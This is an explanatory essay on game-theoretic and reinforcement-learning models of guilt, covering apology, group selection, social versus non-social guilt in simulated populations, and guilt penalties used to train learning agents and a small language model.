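Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread or die out in a population according to their payoffs. It cannot directly represent an emotion, so in *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016) and a shorter essay, *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (2016), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor models what guilty people do. If a behavior succeeds under certain conditions, and guilt causes that behavior in humans, then those conditions should favor guilt.

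O'Connor identifies three situations in which guilty behavior can benefit the person who feels guilt. Where people retaliate against defectors or punish them, guilt can protect someone by discouraging defection. After a mistake, it can lead to an apology that saves a relationship. It can also keep people committed to a risky joint project, as in the stag hunt, where cooperating leaves someone better off only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. Guilt about abandoning the project therefore helps people if their partners are reliable, but otherwise hurts them.

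This method limits what the models can establish. Someone who apologizes out of calculation, shame or fear would get the same payoffs as someone who apologizes out of guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, accept that guilt may not be necessary for any of these behaviors. They argue that because guilt did evolve, the task is to explain how it could have evolved despite its disadvantages. That explanation still needs separate evidence that guilt causes the behavior in the model, and experiments on recalled guilt provide only modest support.

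The models also don't show whether guilt is inherited or learned. Jesse Prinz regards it as a product of upbringing that builds on other emotions. O'Connor's conclusions could hold either way, because people can also teach beneficial habits or copy them from others.

### A model of apology after mistakes

Rosenstock and O'Connor used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which was 95% in their main simulations, so a game lasted 20 rounds on average. In each round, each player had a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. A 20-round game therefore had about a one in three chance of including at least one such mistake.

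The population contains up to five strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a different strategy adopted by a few people cannot spread.

| Strategy | Behavior | Evolutionarily stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | Always |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game | Yes, if apologizing costs anything |
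| Guilt-prone | Plays grim trigger, but apologizes after defecting and forgives a partner who apologizes | Under some conditions |
| Faker | Always defects and apologizes each time | Never |

One accidental defection ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players, and each then gets about 1 point a round instead of 2. When one of two guilt-prone players defects by accident, that player apologizes, the other accepts, and they go back to cooperating. With an average of 19 rounds left, the apology is worth roughly 19 points to each of them.

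But forgiveness gives some players a reason to fake apologies. A guilt-prone player's apology always convinces another guilt-prone player, while a faker's apology succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the faker defects again and has to apologize again. Once a fake apology fails, the victim defects for the rest of the game.

#### Apologies that are hard to fake

If apologies are free and we ignore accidental mistakes, a faker gets 3 points in each round in which the victim cooperates and 1 point in each later round. Two guilt-prone players each get 2 points in every round. Fakers can therefore match them only by fooling their victims for at least half of the rounds.

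In a game that lasts 20 rounds on average, faking apologies is worthwhile only if they work about 95% of the time. If the game lasts five rounds, 75% is enough. People in long relationships can therefore be fairly poor judges of sincerity and still discourage faking, because a faker whose apology fails once misses out on all the remaining rounds.

#### Apologies that are costly

If every fake apology worked, fakers would get 3 points in every round, while guilt-prone players get 2 points from each other. Fakers would do worse than guilt-prone players only if they lost more than 1 point for each apology. Guilt-prone players would lose far fewer points overall because they apologize only after mistakes. If they make one mistake in every hundred rounds, a 1-point deduction for each apology lowers their average payoff by 0.01 points a round.

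O'Connor gives the example of a bakery worker who earns one cupcake a day, steals an extra one, and offers to clean the whole factory to make up for it. The offer makes sense for someone who plans to be honest and keep the job for years, but not for someone who intends to steal again tomorrow.

To deter people who fake apologies, guilt has to make those who feel it bear a material loss, such as by paying compensation, accepting punishment or punishing themselves. Private misery would not deter fakers, because they do not feel it.

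#### When guilty apology is likely to evolve

Even if a population of guilt-prone players can keep out a few fakers, it may be unlikely to arise in the first place. To estimate how likely, Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers. Strategies that earned more than average became more common, and every population ended up either entirely guilt-prone or entirely defecting.

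Guilt-prone players took over more often when fake apologies were less convincing. Of the costs tested, guilt was most likely to evolve at 0.4 points per apology when 95% of fakes worked, and at 0.2 points when 90% worked. When fewer than 90% worked, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened guilt-prone players without doing much more to keep fakers out.

Requiring a modest sacrifice to apologize can help even when guilt-prone players could resist a few fakers without it. In a mixed population, an open defector can exploit a guilt-prone player only once, but a faker may do so for several rounds. A larger sacrifice reduces the number of fakers sooner, so they do less damage.

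Guilt is even more likely to evolve if fakers have to sacrifice more to apologize than guilt-prone people do. This could happen if victims partly read emotions and demand more from someone who seems insincere. Grim-trigger players also help guilt evolve when apologies require little sacrifice, because these players are especially hard on defectors and fakers. When apologies require a large sacrifice, grim trigger does so well that guilt is less likely to evolve.

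Baumeister and colleagues found that people's stories of guilt nearly always involve someone close to them, which fits the importance of long relationships. If guilt spread because it repaired such relationships, its effect on anonymous players in a laboratory may be a by-product.

The model does not explain how guilt gets started, though. Because unconditional defection is always stable, a single guilt-prone person born among defectors loses out. The guilt-prone strategy also combines apologizing with forgiving, and Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they do not explain how the two became linked. A person who apologizes to people who never forgive pays the price for nothing. (Other models reduce the risk of exploitation by having people feel guilty only if their partner does too.)

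Players can also recover from mistakes without apology or remorse. Rosenstock and O'Connor mention players who retaliate only after two defections in a row, and others who sometimes forgive a defection at random. The case for guilt would be stronger if apologizing did better in the model than these simpler forms of tolerance, but Rosenstock and O'Connor did not include them.

### Individual or group selection

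All these explanations rely on benefits to the person who feels guilty, but Deem and Ramsey argue that guilt may have spread partly through group selection. In group selection, groups with a trait outgrow other groups, even though people with the trait do worse than others in their group.

Suppose one group has 80 guilt-prone members and 20 guiltless ones, and another has 20 guilt-prone members and 80 guiltless ones. In the first, where cooperation is common, guilt-prone people have an average of 2 children and guiltless people have 2.2. In the second, the averages are 1 and 1.2. If children take after their parents, the guilt-prone share falls from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 20% to 17% in the second. But the guilt-prone share of the two groups combined rises from 50% to 56%, because the more cooperative group grows much faster.

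This cannot continue indefinitely if the groups stay separate, because guilt is declining in both. People have to keep forming new groups that differ in how many guilt-prone members they have. Most biologists accept that group selection occurs, according to Deem and Ramsey, but they disagree about how strong it is.

The argument that guilt evolved through group selection starts from its costs to the individual. A perfect opportunist would have no general aversion to wrongdoing and would offend only when the risk of discovery was low. A group of such people would suffer, but each of them might do better than a guilt-prone neighbor. Some of the evidence fits either individual or group selection. For example, guilt-prone people commit fewer offenses, and others more often choose them as leaders, which could benefit both them and their groups.

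Deem and Ramsey propose that knowing when guilt evolved could help to show whether group or individual selection favored it. If guilt evolved before people could keep track of reputations, individuals had little to gain from it, and group selection is the more likely explanation. If it is recent, individual selection becomes plausible. Some primatologists see a possible forerunner of guilt in monkeys. In one study, subordinate male macaques mated while the dominant male was away, then behaved submissively when he came back. But the anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks fear of punishment explains such behavior better. In *Guilt by association* (2016), Deem and Ramsey conclude that group selection may have promoted guilt, with individual selection also favoring it under certain conditions.

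O'Connor's models respond to the claim that guilt's costs suggest it evolved through group selection. They show that guilt can benefit the individual who feels it when relationships are long and attempts to fake guilt often fail. O'Connor thinks early human groups probably met many of the necessary conditions. The models make group selection less necessary as an explanation, though they do not rule it out.

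Ramsey and Deem have since developed their own account of how guilt could evolve through individual selection, though they remain open to group selection. They now think guilt probably appeared late in human evolution, which makes individual selection plausible by their earlier test. They think selection at first favored guilt mainly because it restored cooperation after an offense, much as Trivers suggested, and less because it prevented the offense.

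Ramsey and Deem try to use empathy to explain why victims would forgive a confessed wrongdoer whom they could exploit or banish. Empathy seems to be older than guilt, since simple forms of it occur in many animals. Seeing a wrongdoer suffer distresses people, and they can relieve their own distress by relieving the wrongdoer's. Empathy also tends to reduce anger. It could therefore limit how much victims demand before they forgive, a limit that O'Connor's model does not explain. Confession and compensation are risky enough to show that the wrongdoer's guilt is probably real.

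Empathy is a reasonable explanation for forgiveness, but it does not explain why guilt in particular would evolve. People also feel for someone who is ashamed or frightened, so empathy would have favored those emotions too. Ramsey and Deem object that Frank's reputation route fails to distinguish guilt from other motives, but the same objection therefore applies to much of their own account.

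## When guilt-prone strategies spread in a population

Guilt-prone people surrounded by defectors do badly if they keep cooperating. They could avoid this through social guilt, which they feel only toward partners who cooperate or who feel guilty about their own defections. Non-social guilt follows every defection, whatever the partner does or feels.

Computer scientists have compared social and non-social guilt by simulating populations of simple agents that copy each other's strategies. When everyone interacts with everyone else, non-social guilt dies out, but social guilt can spread if it lowers an agent's payoff by a moderate amount. When agents interact only with a few neighbors, both kinds can survive.

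### Counting wrongs

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a threshold and a count of the actions it considers wrong, which here are defections. The count starts at zero and rises by one with each defection. Once it reaches the threshold, the agent can relieve its guilt by giving up γ points, which lowers the count by one. The lost points represent an apology or self-punishment, and the partner does not receive them.

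Pereira and colleagues focused on two extreme thresholds. Emotional agents have a threshold of zero and feel guilty after a single defection. Unemotional agents have an infinite threshold, so they never feel guilty or lose γ. Emotional agents that defect are either adaptive or persistent. Adaptive agents defect in the first round, feel guilty, and cooperate from then on. Persistent agents feel guilty but keep defecting, and lose γ each time.

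The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. The payoffs are therefore T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Each game lasts 10 rounds, and each of the 100 agents plays all the others.

Agents then compare their average scores and tend to copy agents that score higher. They copy an agent with the same score half the time, one that scores a point more 73% of the time, and one that scores a point less 27% of the time. Agents also switch to a random strategy, but so rarely that one strategy usually takes over the whole population before the next appears. The results therefore show how much of the time the population uses each strategy.

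### Why non-social guilt fails

When an adaptive agent with non-social guilt meets an unemotional defector, both defect in the first round and get nothing. The adaptive agent then loses γ and cooperates for nine rounds, losing a point each time, while the defector gains 2 points each time. Over the ten rounds, the adaptive agent averages −0.9 − 0.1γ points a round and the defector averages 1.8.

Two adaptive agents average 0.9 − 0.1γ each. A defector that exploits an adaptive agent earns more than this, and the adaptive agent earns less than 0, the payoff each agent gets when two defectors meet. Defection is therefore more profitable whichever strategy is common, regardless of γ. In the simulations, unemotional defectors took over at every value of γ.

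### Why social guilt can succeed

In Pereira and colleagues' second model, agents feel guilty about defecting only if their partner cooperated or showed guilt. An adaptive agent that meets an unemotional defector sees no guilt, feels none, and keeps defecting. These are the average points per round for the strategy named in each row:

| | Against an adaptive agent | Against an unemotional defector | Against a persistent agent |
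|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptive agent** | 0.9 − 0.1γ | 0 | −0.9 − 0.1γ |
| **Unemotional defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Persistent agent** | 1.8 − γ | 0 | −γ |

Pereira and colleagues compared two strategies by asking which one earns more when half the population uses each. The strategy that earns more is called risk-dominant. In a large population, a single agent using it is more likely to take over a population using the other strategy than the reverse.

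Adaptive agents have the advantage over unemotional defectors if 0.9 − 0.1γ is above 0, that is, if γ is below 9. Relieving their guilt lowers their payoff by γ once, and they gain a point in each of the nine rounds that follow. If γ is above 9, they lose more by relieving guilt than they gain from the cooperation.

Persistent agents are more dangerous because they show guilt. An adaptive agent that sees this guilt responds by cooperating, and the persistent agent exploits that cooperation for the rest of the game. Adding up each strategy's payoffs shows that adaptive agents have the advantage if −0.2γ > 1.8 − 2γ, which simplifies to γ > 1. A higher γ hurts persistent agents much more because they lose γ ten times, while adaptive agents lose it only once.

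Social guilt therefore beats both kinds of defector when γ is between 1 and 9. More generally, γ must exceed the cost of cooperating but stay below the net benefit of mutual cooperation multiplied by the number of rounds after the first. Raising the benefit from 2 to 4 widens the range to 1 to 27, and playing 100 rounds instead of 10 widens it to 1 to 99.

Adaptive agents did less well in the simulations than expected from this range. With a benefit of 2, they were the most common type only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5. When γ was 1.1, they controlled the population about 67% of the time, compared with 30% for unemotional defectors. With a benefit of 4, they were the most common type until γ reached about 5.

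The two conditions omit unemotional cooperators, who never feel guilty because they never defect. An adaptive agent that meets a cooperator gains an extra point by defecting in the first round but loses γ, and two adaptive agents also miss a round of mutual cooperation. When γ is above 1, cooperators therefore have an advantage over adaptive agents and tend to replace them. Defectors can then exploit the cooperators and take over. Because the guilt needed to keep out persistent agents also lets cooperators spread, social guilt does best when γ is barely above 1.

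### Tolerating a few wrongs

Pereira and colleagues also tested thresholds between the two extremes. With a threshold of 3, adaptive agents defect four times before they feel guilty, then cooperate with each other for the last six rounds. This leaves fewer cooperative rounds to make up for the loss of γ, so social guilt beats unemotional defectors only if γ is below 6. At a threshold of 8, there is no range of γ in which social guilt beats them.

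But agents with a threshold of 3 are harder to replace than those with a threshold of zero, because they exploit unemotional cooperators for four rounds instead of one. Under the model's payoffs, they have the advantage over cooperators whenever γ is below 4, while agents with a threshold of zero have it only when γ is below 1. This probably explains why adaptive agents were common across a wide range of intermediate thresholds.

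A population does not cooperate much if its agents defect four times before cooperating. Pereira and colleagues found that cooperation was highest at the lowest guilt threshold at which adaptive agents were about as common as they could be. They tested one threshold at a time, so their results do not show what happens when agents that feel guilty immediately meet agents that feel guilty only after several defections.

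### The cost of reading a partner

Knowing whether a partner feels guilty takes effort. In their 2025 study, Cimpeanu and colleagues added a cost for observing the partner's guilt or showing one's own. Agents with non-social guilt avoid this cost because they only need to know their own actions. Pereira and colleagues had tested social and non-social guilt in separate populations, but Cimpeanu and colleagues put them together to see whether non-social guilt would replace social guilt.

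There are six strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | When it feels guilty about defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never defects |
| Unemotional defector | Always defects | Never |
| Persistent non-social | Always defects | Always |
| Adaptive non-social | Defects once, then cooperates | Always |
| Persistent social | Always defects | Only if the partner cooperates or feels guilty too |
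| Adaptive social | Defects, but cooperates once it has felt guilty | Only if the partner cooperates or feels guilty too |

Let s be the reading cost. When two adaptive social agents meet, each loses s only once, because they cooperate after the first round. Against an unemotional defector, an adaptive social agent keeps checking for guilt that never appears, so it loses s in all ten rounds. It therefore has the advantage over unemotional defectors only if γ is below 9 − 11s. It has the advantage over both kinds of persistent agent only if γ is above 1 + s/9.

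A reading cost of 0.1 narrows the range of γ from 1–9 to about 1.01–7.9. Almost all of the change is at the upper end because the cost most affects agents that meet defectors. If the reading cost is above about 0.72, no value of γ meets both conditions.

A small reading cost does much more damage in a simulated population than this narrowing suggests. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations*, an earlier version of the study, reported how often each strategy was in control when γ was 1.5:

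| Reading cost | Range of γ that favors social guilt | Adaptive social agents in control | Unemotional defectors in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 51% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 1.01 to 7.9 | 24% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.06 to 3.5 | 0% | 100% |

A γ of 1.5 is within the range in every row, yet social guilt disappears when the reading cost is 0.5, partly because it has to start with a single agent. Without a reading cost, a lone adaptive social agent among defectors scores 0, as they do, and a second one gives both an advantage. With a reading cost of 0.1, a lone agent loses 0.1 points per round, and adaptive social agents outscore defectors only once they make up about 12% of the population. With a reading cost of 0.5, they need to make up about 42%, a share they will rarely reach by chance.

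### From guilt to defection and back

Even when social guilt takes over, it may not last. In a population of adaptive social agents, everyone feels guilty after the first round and cooperates afterward, so checking whether a partner feels guilty is unnecessary. An adaptive non-social agent behaves the same way without checking. With a reading cost of 0.1 points per game, it saves 0.01 points a round, which is enough for non-social guilt to spread gradually.

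Once most agents have stopped checking, an unemotional defector can exploit them and average 1.8 points a round. Defectors then take over. Adaptive social agents can return because they cooperate with each other but not with defectors, and the cycle begins again.

A similar cycle passes through unemotional cooperators if γ and the reading cost add up to more than 1. These cooperators replace adaptive social agents because they lose nothing to guilt, and defectors then replace the cooperators. This cycle explains why defectors were in control 44% of the time in the table even when the reading cost was zero.

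Both cycles begin because the effort of checking for protection against defectors is wasted when there are none. By the time a defector appears, few agents may still be checking. Non-social guilt hardly ever dominated the population because defectors replaced it so quickly.

### Agents that interact only with neighbors

People interact with some people more than others. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore also arranged 900 agents on a 30-by-30 square lattice, where each agent plays its four immediate neighbors and can copy only them. Opposite edges of the lattice join up, so every agent has the same number of neighbors. Each simulation started with a random mix of all six strategies in equal proportions and ran for a million steps. The researchers averaged the results over the last 100,000 steps and repeated each simulation 30 times.

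With a benefit of 2 and a reading cost of 0 or 0.1, adaptive social agents were the dominant type when γ was between about 1 and 8. This range is much wider than the 1 to 1.5 in Pereira and colleagues' population, where everyone interacted. Non-social guilt also survived in some lattice simulations, at intermediate values of γ and reading costs of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

Clustering explains this. Agents copy their neighbors, so those with the same strategy tend to end up next to each other. Cooperators therefore receive most of the benefits of each other's cooperation. Defectors can exploit only the agents at the edge of a cluster.

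Suppose the benefit is 4, γ is 1.5, and a straight border separates adaptive non-social agents from unemotional defectors. Each round, a guilty agent on the border earns 2.55 points from each of its three neighbors of the same type and loses 1.05 to its one defecting neighbor, for a total of 6.6. A defector on the border has one guilty neighbor to exploit and earns 3.6. The defector is therefore much more likely to copy the guilty agent than the reverse, although defectors would always win if everyone played everyone.

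Clustering does not always help guilty agents. If the benefit is 2, the guilty agent on the border gets only 1.2 and the defector gets 1.8, so defection tends to spread. The shape of the cluster also matters, because even with a benefit of 4, a guilty agent at a corner with two defectors beside it gets only 3 points.

Other strategies can protect agents with non-social guilt. Adaptive social agents cooperate with them, since each sees the other's guilt, but not with defectors. Agents with non-social guilt can therefore live behind a border of adaptive social agents and avoid the reading cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that guilt-prone agents often lived in communities with each other and with unemotional cooperators.

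### Networks with hubs

In real social networks, unlike on a lattice, a few people have many contacts and most have only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues modeled this with scale-free networks of 1,000 agents. These networks grow one agent at a time, and each newcomer is more likely to connect to agents that already have many connections. The average agent had four neighbors, as on the lattice, but some became hubs with far more. The researchers generated ten networks and ran 20 simulations on each for every combination of costs and benefits.

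With a benefit of 2, the results were similar to those on the lattice, with slightly less cooperation when the reading cost was 0.5. With a benefit of 4, cooperation was higher than on the lattice over a wide range of costs. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the increase to non-social guilt, which became fairly common at all the costs they tested. Social guilt also did well, even when γ was very large, if the reading cost was low.

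Hubs help cooperative strategies because their neighbors tend to copy them. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbors, all adaptive non-social agents, and the benefit is again 4 and γ is 1.5. If the hub is an unemotional defector, it gets 72 points a round at first. But its neighbors copy the hub because of its high score, and once they have all become defectors, it gets nothing. If the hub is also an adaptive non-social agent, it gets 51 points a round and keeps getting them as its neighbors copy it.

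This advantage depends partly on agents comparing total points, which lets a hub outscore its neighbors just by playing more games. If agents compared average points per game instead, hubs might have less influence and might help cooperative strategies less.

### When guilt is not responsible for cooperation

Cooperation can increase on a network without guilt becoming more effective. On the lattice with a benefit of 4, unemotional cooperators were the dominant type for a wide range of guilt and reading costs, so in many of these simulations most of the agents that cooperated could not feel guilt. Adaptive social agents dominated only when γ was high.

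Guilt may still have helped unemotional cooperators indirectly. Adaptive social agents can drive out defectors and then be replaced by unemotional cooperators, who by then face little exploitation. But clustering can also protect unemotional cooperators, just as it protects agents with non-social guilt. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, with a benefit of 4 and no guilt-prone agents nearby, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbors gets 8 points and the defector facing it gets 4. Earlier research found that scale-free networks can greatly increase cooperation even in one-shot dilemmas.

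Comparing a network with a population where everyone interacts therefore mixes the effect of guilt with the effect of the network. A better test would compare the same network with and without guilt-prone strategies. Cimpeanu and colleagues took a step towards this by marking the level of cooperation due to network structure alone on some of their plots for scale-free networks, but not for the lattice. Where that baseline is high, only the cooperation above it can be attributed to guilt.

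The evidence that guilt promotes cooperation is clearer in populations where everyone interacts with everyone else. Defectors would win there if the only other agents were unemotional cooperators, so cooperation depends on adaptive social agents. The evidence is also fairly clear on the lattice with a benefit of 2, where adaptive social agents were themselves the dominant type.

### Mistakes and retaliation

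Agents in these models never defect by accident, unlike the players in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model and in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019). This omission matters because repairing relationships after accidents may be one of guilt's main benefits. Without accidents, an emotional agent that always means to cooperate never feels guilty and behaves like an unemotional cooperator. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore left that strategy out, so every guilt-prone agent in their study begins with a deliberate defection.

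*Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, a companion paper by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, points out that this approach differs from Rosenstock and O'Connor's, in which guilt-prone players do not defect first. These players seem closer to what people usually mean by guilt-prone than players who exploit every new partner once before reforming.

The populations also contain no unemotional agents that retaliate, such as a player who cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Two such players would cooperate in all ten rounds and average 1 point each, while two adaptive social agents with a γ of 1.5 average only 0.75, even with no reading cost. A player who copies also loses only 1 point to an unemotional defector before starting to defect. In a game without mistakes, this player would get the main advantage of social guilt, refusing to cooperate with defectors,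 without losing any points to guilt.

This is a serious problem for the claim that guilt is what allows cooperation to spread. The comparison between social and non-social guilt shows that cooperation has to depend on how the partner behaves, but not that this dependence has to involve guilt. A model that included both accidents and retaliation would be a fairer test, because guilt might then help by ending cycles of revenge.

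### Faked guilt

Social guilt also requires agents to recognize guilt correctly. Pereira and colleagues treat apologies as honest signals, and in the later study, agents that give up some payoff to read others' guilt always read it correctly.

Persistent agents show guilt and keep exploiting their partners, like the fakers in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, but they lose as much for each display of guilt as sincere agents do. Suppose instead that fakers lose less than sincere agents, whose γ is 1.5, and that the reading cost is zero. The payoffs then imply that adaptive social agents have the advantage only if fakers lose at least 1.05 points for each display. A faker who loses only 0.3 would average 1.5 points a round against an adaptive social agent, twice what two adaptive social agents get from each other.

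In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Rosenstock, who was not involved in the 2025 study, asks what besides paying real money could count as a verifiable cost for an AI system. A chatbot loses little or nothing by apologizing, so its apology is poor evidence that it won't offend again. Rosenstock also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a single study with so many assumptions, but values it for exploring where guilt can and cannot last.

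### Guilt as a loss of points

In these models, guilt directly reduces the points that determine whether others copy an agent, so it is more like compensation or self-punishment than a private feeling. If guilt were painful but didn't reduce an agent's points, γ would be zero. Persistent agents could then show guilt without losing points, and adaptive social agents would have no advantage over them.

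The agents also do not consider γ when they decide what to do. Their strategies are fixed, so a persistent agent keeps defecting even when each defection loses it more than it gains. γ makes persistent agents less successful, so fewer others copy them, whereas in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma it deters defection in advance. The models can help explain how a habit of feeling guilty and then reforming might spread. But because every guilt-prone agent defects before it feels guilty, the models do not test whether the prospect of guilt prevents the first defection.

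## Guilt penalties in learning agents

The agents in the evolutionary models have fixed strategies, but a reinforcement learning agent changes its behavior by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Researchers can give it something like guilt by subtracting a penalty from its reward when it harms or disappoints another agent. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of altering a reward to steer what an agent learns. The penalty lowers the reward the agent learns from without changing its score in the game.

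### One learning update

Suppose an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against a partner who always cooperates. It keeps an estimate of the reward from each action. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Say both estimates are 3, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent defects. This is the update with and without a guilt cost, γ, of 2.5:

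| | No penalty | Penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward for defecting** | 5 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |
| **New estimate for defecting** | 3 + 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 3.2 | 3 + 0.1 × (2.5 − 3) = 2.95 |

The estimate for cooperating is still 3, so the agent now prefers to defect if there is no penalty and to cooperate if there is one. With more experience, its estimate for defecting will approach 5 without the penalty or 2.5 with it.

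An untrained agent has to defect before the penalty can affect it. After training, the lower estimate discourages defection in advance, much as anticipated guilt does in people. In more complicated games, a neural network replaces the two estimates. The consequences of an action may also come hundreds of steps later, which makes them much harder to learn from.

### Agents that dislike being ahead

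In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, based on Fehr and Schmidt's model. They describe the dislike of being ahead of others as a "reductionist" model of guilt and the dislike of being behind as a similar model of envy.

Groups of five agents played two video games in which each apple eaten is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Agents in both games can also fine each other, losing 1 point to take 50 from the target.

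Agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step wouldn't show much about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. An agent can then be penalized for the same reward over many steps, so even a small penalty adds up. Suppose the totals keep 95% of their value at each step, and one agent eats an apple worth 1 point while the others eat nothing. Its lead is 1 point, then 0.95, and so on, which adds up to 20. With the weight of 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the penalties eventually add up to 1 point, the full value of the apple.

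In Cleanup, ordinary learning agents failed to cooperate, but groups of five agents with a guilt penalty found a solution in which two regularly cleaned. Cleaning lets the others eat, so it quickly reduces an agent's lead over them. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty, which suggests that the penalty works by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid behavior whose harm appears only later.

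Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples unpicked. Envy helped much more, because envious agents fined those that took too many apples. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing, although the group lost a great deal to fines.

Concern for others' rewards can also produce cooperation without penalizing agents for earning more than others. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, rewarded agents both for raising others' expected future rewards and for making those rewards more equal. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents, and their earnings were more equal.

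### Agents that estimate what others expect

An agent that dislikes being ahead does not need to know what anyone expects of it. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that do, since their penalty is based on simple guilt. After each game, an agent goes through four steps:

1. It learns whether it and its partner each behaved cooperatively.
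2. It updates its belief about how likely the partner is to cooperate, and its second-order belief about how likely the partner thinks it is to cooperate.
3. It uses both beliefs to calculate the payoff the partner expected.
4. If the partner got less than that, it subtracts θ times the shortfall from its own reward.

In one stag hunt, two stag hunters get 40 points each and two hare hunters get 20 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 30. Suppose an agent's partner is hunting a hare but expected 25 points. If the agent also hunts a hare, the partner gets 20, a shortfall of 5, and the agent's guilt penalty is 5θ. If the agent hunts the stag, it gets nothing, but the partner gets 30 and is not disappointed. The agent therefore prefers the stag if 5θ is more than the 20 points it gives up, which happens when θ is above 4.

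In this experiment, θ was 200, so if the partner seems to expect more than 20.1 points, hunting the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. If the partner expects 20 or less, no value of θ would make an agent hunt the stag alone.

The researchers compared these agents with several others:

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stag hunt above | Guilty agents that do not update their second-order beliefs | Updating beliefs led to more cooperation, especially when agents were unlikely to cooperate at first |
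| Groups playing a similar stag hunt | Agents that cooperate more after making the same choice as their partner and less after making a different one | Groups of guilty agents earned more, and adding one guilty agent to a small group of the others raised the group's earnings |
| Hunting on a 4-by-4 grid, starting near the hares | Selfish agents, inequity-averse agents and guilty agents that do not update their second-order beliefs | Selfish agents never learned to cooperate, and the agents that updated their beliefs learned fastest |
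| Fighting a dangerous animal together on an island | Agents designed to explore in ways that influence each other | Adding the belief model and guilt helped teams learn to attack together sooner |

When the agents on the grid started near the stag, inequity-averse agents did about as well as guilt-averse ones. Estimating what others expected therefore helped most when agents had to give up an easy selfish option. The island experiment added beliefs and guilt together, so it cannot show how much guilt contributed.

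All these games were stag hunts or variations on them, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, so guilt only had to help agents reach mutual cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma is a harder test because an agent gains by defecting even when cooperation is well established.

### Penalties for defecting on a cooperator

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi defined several moral rewards for learning agents and tested them on pairs of agents in games including the prisoner's dilemma. The reward most like guilt penalizes an agent by a fixed amount for defecting on a partner that cooperated in its previous game. This resembles the conditional version of γ, but it depends on the partner's last move instead of the current one.

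In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) then let agents choose their partners. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of eight other types, including selfish, kind and aggressive ones. When the eight agents of the same type had the guilt-like penalty, about 60% of choices were cooperative by the end. The figure was about 70% when those eight instead tried to maximize the joint payoff or received a reward for every act of cooperation.

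The guilty agents almost always cooperated. But they tended to choose aggressive partners, which exploited them, and they earned fewer points than any other type.

Their apparently self-defeating choice of defectors was the safest way to avoid the penalty. Their reward consisted only of this 5-point penalty and did not include the points they won or lost in the game. All agents also acted at random in 5% of games, so even one that had learned to cooperate would defect by accident in 2.5% of games. These accidental defections would lose it an average of 0.125 points a game against partners that had just cooperated and nothing against partners that had just defected.

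This incentive seems to arise because guilt is the agent's only motive, so adding the game's payoffs to the reward should remove it. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points in this game and mutual defection 1. Even with occasional accidents and the guilt penalty subtracted, a guilty agent would average about 2.9 points against a steady cooperator. It would average at most 1 against a steady defector, so it would have a good reason to choose the cooperator.

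#### Training a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) applied the same idea to Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, which they fine-tuned by having it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model lost 3 points of reward whenever it defected on an opponent that had cooperated in the previous round. In this game, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so a selfish player facing this penalty would cooperate after its opponent had cooperated.

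The model learned to follow the moral rewards, and this training could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other games in which each player has two options, and some of the moral strategies carried over. But the behavior broke down when the researchers swapped the meanings of the labels for cooperating and defecting. This suggests that the model had partly learned which label to produce and had not fully learned to consider how its action would affect the other player.

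Transfer to another small game is also a modest test, because the model still chooses between two labeled options with known payoffs. An agent negotiating a contract would first have to recognize that it could cooperate or defect.

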